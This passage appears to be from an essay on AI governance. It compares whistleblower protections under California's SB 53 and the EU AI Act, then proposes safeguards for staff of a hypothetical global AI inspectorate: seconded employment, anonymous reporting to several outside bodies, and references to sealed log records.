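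California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only when they warn about catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed the law's coverage, mainly to employees whose job is to manage such risks. An engineer in another department who discovers a problem may have no protection, and Ellsberg's and Snowden's disclosures give no reason to expect that whistleblowers will hold the jobs the law covers.

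The European Union goes further. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act have had legal protection against retaliation since 2 August 2026. They can use a confidential online channel, and officials must normally tell them within three months what has been done about the report. AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers, warns that the protection depends on having a contract under EU law. A researcher employed in San Francisco could therefore use the channel but have no EU protection if she were fired for it.

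All these laws rely on a court that can order an employer to pay compensation or take someone back, and a global enforcer could ignore such an order. Its staff would be safer if member states employed them, lent them to the inspectorate for a fixed term and guaranteed them a job afterwards, because anyone the inspectorate sent home would still have work.

Physical safety is harder to guarantee. An American judge dismissed the charges against Ellsberg in 1973 after learning that men working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Snowden escaped prosecution by staying in Russia. A whistleblower from a global enforcer might have neither an independent judge nor a country beyond the enforcer's reach. The mandate could forbid the inspectorate from arresting anyone, but that ban would offer little protection unless the states kept their own police and courts.

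She would also need somewhere to report. If the only channel led to the inspectorate's own ethics office, the director could suppress her report by controlling that office. Suppose instead that there are five outside bodies, and that a faction has an independent 30 per cent chance of capturing each one. The chance that it captures all five is about 0.2 per cent, but the chance that it captures at least one is 83 per cent, so a whistleblower who reports to all five under her own name will probably reveal her identity to the faction. She should be able to report anonymously, with a code that lets her answer questions later.

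Any of the five recipients could leak a secret to evaders. She can reduce that danger by sending only the number of a sealed record in the inspectorate's log and an explanation of what is wrong with the record. The recipients can then demand that the inspectorate open it to cleared overseers. If nobody logged the abuse, she will need other evidence that the recipients can check without trusting her, such as a recording or the date on which a site lost its power.
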